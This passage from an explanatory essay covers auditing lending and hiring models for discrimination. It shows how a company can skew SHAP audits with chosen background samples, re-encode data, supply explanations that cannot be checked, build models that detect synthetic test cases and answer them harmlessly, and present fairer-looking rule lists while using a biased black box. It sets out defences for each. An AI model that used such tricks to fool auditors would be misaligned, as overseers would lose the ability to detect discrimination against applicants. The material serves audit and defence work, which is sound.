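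Suppose a model gives female clerks a score of 0.4 and everyone else 0.6. All the women who apply are clerks, while half the men are clerks and half are managers. The auditor runs SHAP to explain the women's scores, using the men as the background sample.

A female clerk and a male clerk differ only in gender, so gender gets the whole difference of −0.2. A female clerk and a male manager differ in both gender and occupation. Changing only the manager's gender or only his occupation leaves the output at 0.6. The output falls only when both change, so each feature gets −0.1.

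| Men in the background data | Men's outputs | Gender | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half clerks, half managers | All 0.6 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Managers only | All 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

By sending only managers, the bank reduces gender's share of the gap from three-quarters to half. Every man has an output of 0.6 in both versions, so comparing outputs could not reveal the selection. Comparing occupations would reveal it if the auditor knew how many male applicants were clerks. But a bank can anticipate that check too. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Laberge and colleagues' method is designed to keep the selected data close to the original distribution.

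Letting the auditor draw the sample is safer. The bank supplies a numbered list of all applications, the auditor picks numbers at random, and the bank sends those files. The list has to come first, because a bank that already knew the numbers could arrange the list so that they selected the files it wanted. The auditor needs no more records than before, so an agreement to limit the data for privacy reasons can stay in place. If the auditor draws 200 men in the example, about 100 should be clerks, and the chance of getting fewer than 80 is about one in 500.

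An incomplete list or a falsified file can still mislead an auditor who selects cases at random. The auditor could ask some applicants for the letters the bank sent them and check that their applications are on the list with the right decision. A random sample can also miss a small group by chance, unless the auditor draws extra cases from groups that seem at risk.

The reasons for these precautions come from how SHAP calculates its averages, not from experiments. Baniecki and Biecek listed biased sampling among the attacks that had no published defence, and found few defences for global explanations.

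### Who controls the encoding

An auditor can deal with the encoding by asking for each application as the applicant filled it in, along with the program that converts it for the model, and treating the program and the model as a single black box. LIME or SHAP then changes the original answers, the program converts the changed answers, and the model produces its output.

For the lender whose model adds 0.01 per year of age, replacing all ages under 50 with 40 shrank the youngest applicant's attribution from −0.10 to −0.025. An auditor who computes the attribution from the original ages gets −0.10. If the lender's deployed system converts ages into ranges before making decisions, the audit will run the same conversion, and a smaller attribution for age will be correct.

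The original answers also preserve any racial categories that the company would have merged. If the form never asked about race, controlling the encoding will not help, and the auditor has to get data on race elsewhere.

When a company will supply only converted data, the auditor can at least run the model on it and compare the outputs with those the company recorded. Changing the youngest applicant's age from 30 to 40 raises the model's output for her by 0.10, which the comparison would reveal. If the company recorded only yes-or-no decisions, the auditor would notice the change only if it moved her output across the cut-off.

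### Checking explanations that the company supplies

In the audits so far, the auditor runs LIME or SHAP. A company might instead explain each decision itself and let outsiders check whether the explanations are true. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that this check can require an impractical amount of data.

In this setup, the auditor sees only a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and the company's explanation for each, and cannot submit new cases. An explanation consists of a region $R_x$ around the case $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that should reproduce the model's decisions inside that region. For example, the company might explain an applicant's approval by saying that the model approves everyone with a similar income and age.

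The first quantity in their test is the local error, the share of cases in the region for which the rule gives the wrong decision:

$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

The auditor chooses the largest error to tolerate, $\gamma$, and tries to estimate the share of all cases whose explanations reach or exceed it:

$$L_\gamma=\Pr\bigl[L(x)\geq\gamma\bigr]$$

With $\gamma=0.1$, a result of 0.3 would mean that 30% of applicants received an explanation that is wrong for at least a tenth of the people it covers.

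To estimate the local error, the auditor needs other cases inside the region. Suppose there are 20 independent features and each explanation covers the middle half of the values of every feature. The region then contains $0.5^{20}$ of the population, or about one applicant in a million. An auditor with 10,000 cases has about a 1% chance of finding another case in a given region, and would need around 100 million cases to expect 100 there. With two features, the region would contain a quarter of the population, and 10,000 cases would be more than enough.

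Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this limit applies to any auditor with such access, whatever method the auditor uses. The number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the smallest region's share of the population. With fewer cases, the auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations. The two researchers also give a procedure that uses half of the cases to check the explanations of the other half, and it succeeds when the regions are large enough.

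A company could make its regions larger, but a simple rule may then no longer fit them. In an example by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different decision from the other two. Any linear explanation for a ball-shaped region around a case on the outer sphere either has a large local error or covers a share of the data that shrinks exponentially with the number of features.

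Baniecki and Biecek describe a similar finding by Merrer and Trédan, who studied a service that hides the real reasons for its decisions by giving users explanations from a fairer-looking model. In Merrer and Trédan's experiments, users would have needed an impractically large number of queries to detect the deception.

An average of supplied explanations is no easier to verify than the explanations themselves. Averaging 10,000 scores removes much of the random error, but a company can shift every score in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove that shift. If the company supplies only the average, the auditor has even less to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard a small local error as necessary but not sufficient for trust, so passing the test would not make the average trustworthy either.

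The theorem does not apply to SHAP, whose scores do not come with a region or a local rule. It also does not cover auditors who can submit new cases, because they could place cases inside a region instead of waiting for real ones to fall there. The model might, however, detect these synthetic cases and answer them differently. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users who see only decisions and explanations can never audit complex models, and that an independent auditor needs more access to the model, possibly including its parameters or training data.

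### Evidence that does not depend on an explanation method

An auditor checking whether a bank discriminates can also look for evidence other than LIME and SHAP explanations. Each kind of evidence requires different access and misses different things.

| Evidence | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes by group | Decisions and group membership for all real applicants | The reason for a gap; harm to a small subgroup |
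| Paired cases that differ in a sensitive feature | Permission to submit cases, preferably to the deployed system | Proxy features; special treatment of test cases |
| Records of deployed decisions | Decisions made before the audit, with the data behind them | Altered or missing records; situations that have not yet occurred |
| Model internals | Code and parameters, and perhaps training data | Proxy features; whether the bank uses this version |
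| A model people can read | The formula or rules that make the real decisions | Proxy features; steps taken after the model's output |

Outcomes by group are the most direct evidence of unequal results. In the earlier example, the bank's model ignores gender, but its cut-off is 0.6 for men and 0.7 for women. If half of each sex score 0.7 or more and another fifth score between 0.6 and 0.7, an auditor can see from the decisions alone that the bank approves 70% of men and 50% of women.

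Approval rates do not show why decisions differ, and equal rates for women and men can hide a problem, for instance if the bank refuses many young women but approves unusually many older ones. A company can also manipulate these rates. Baniecki and Biecek describe how Fukuchi and colleagues selected data samples that made a model look fair by such measures. Auditors should therefore calculate approval rates from all decisions or from a sample they drew themselves.

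In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for the sensitive feature and compares the answers. Rawal and colleagues cite a hiring test of this kind, in which researchers gave a language model résumés that differed only in name and political orientation. The model's choices of candidates for an information-technology job hardly depended on race, gender or politics.

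A pair tests only what the auditor changes. If the auditor changes the sex field from female to male but leaves the title as Ms, model $g$ will return the same output for both, although it rejects every man. Changing the title as well solves this, but deciding whether the man should also have a different occupation or a shorter career break is harder. Auditors can also detect more from scores than from decisions alone. A penalty of 0.01 for women changes the score in every pair, but it changes the decision only for applicants very close to the cut-off.

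Paired cases are synthetic, so a model built to detect synthetic inputs could give them harmless answers. An unusual combination, such as a man with the title Ms, would be easy to detect. Realistic pairs are harder to distinguish from ordinary cases, especially if the auditor submits them through the website that real applicants use, where the bank has no reason to expect a test.

Decisions that the bank made before the audit are harder to tailor to the auditor. The auditor can run the old applications through the model under audit and compare its answers with the recorded decisions. If they differ, the bank may have replaced the model or changed its decisions afterwards, but a match doesn't rule out manipulation, because Slack and colleagues' method preserves the discriminatory answers for real cases. The auditor can look for this discrimination in the records by comparing the decisions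 for women and men with similar incomes and occupations. With many features there may be few close matches, and the records omit people who never applied because they expected a refusal.

Auditors often have more access to records than to the model. As Rawal and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act, Article 74(12) gives the authorities that supervise high-risk systems access to the training, validation and testing data. Article 74(13) gives them access to the source code only in limited circumstances, such as when testing and the company's documentation have proved insufficient. LIME, SHAP and tests with paired cases all require submitting new cases to see how the system responds, which these authorities normally cannot do.

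Access to the model's internals can settle questions that queries leave open. An auditor who reads the code might find the detector, or confirm that the model never reads the sex field. But Baniecki and Biecek list several attacks that adjust a neural network's parameters to change its explanations while keeping its predictions almost the same, and reading millions of parameters would not reveal the purpose of the adjustment. The auditor also has to verify that the code matches the system in use.

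If a bank makes its decisions with a short formula or a list of rules, the auditor can read any penalty for gender directly, without synthetic inputs or background data. The auditor still has to look for proxies for gender, such as a rule about career breaks.

An auditor who is given a readable model must also check that it is the one making the decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues, whose work Baniecki and Biecek describe, produced lists of rules that closely copied an unfair black box but looked fairer. A bank could present such a list as its model while still using the black box. The auditor can apply the rules to past applications and compare the results with the recorded decisions. If the list made those decisions, it should reproduce all of them, so even a 3% mismatch would need an explanation.
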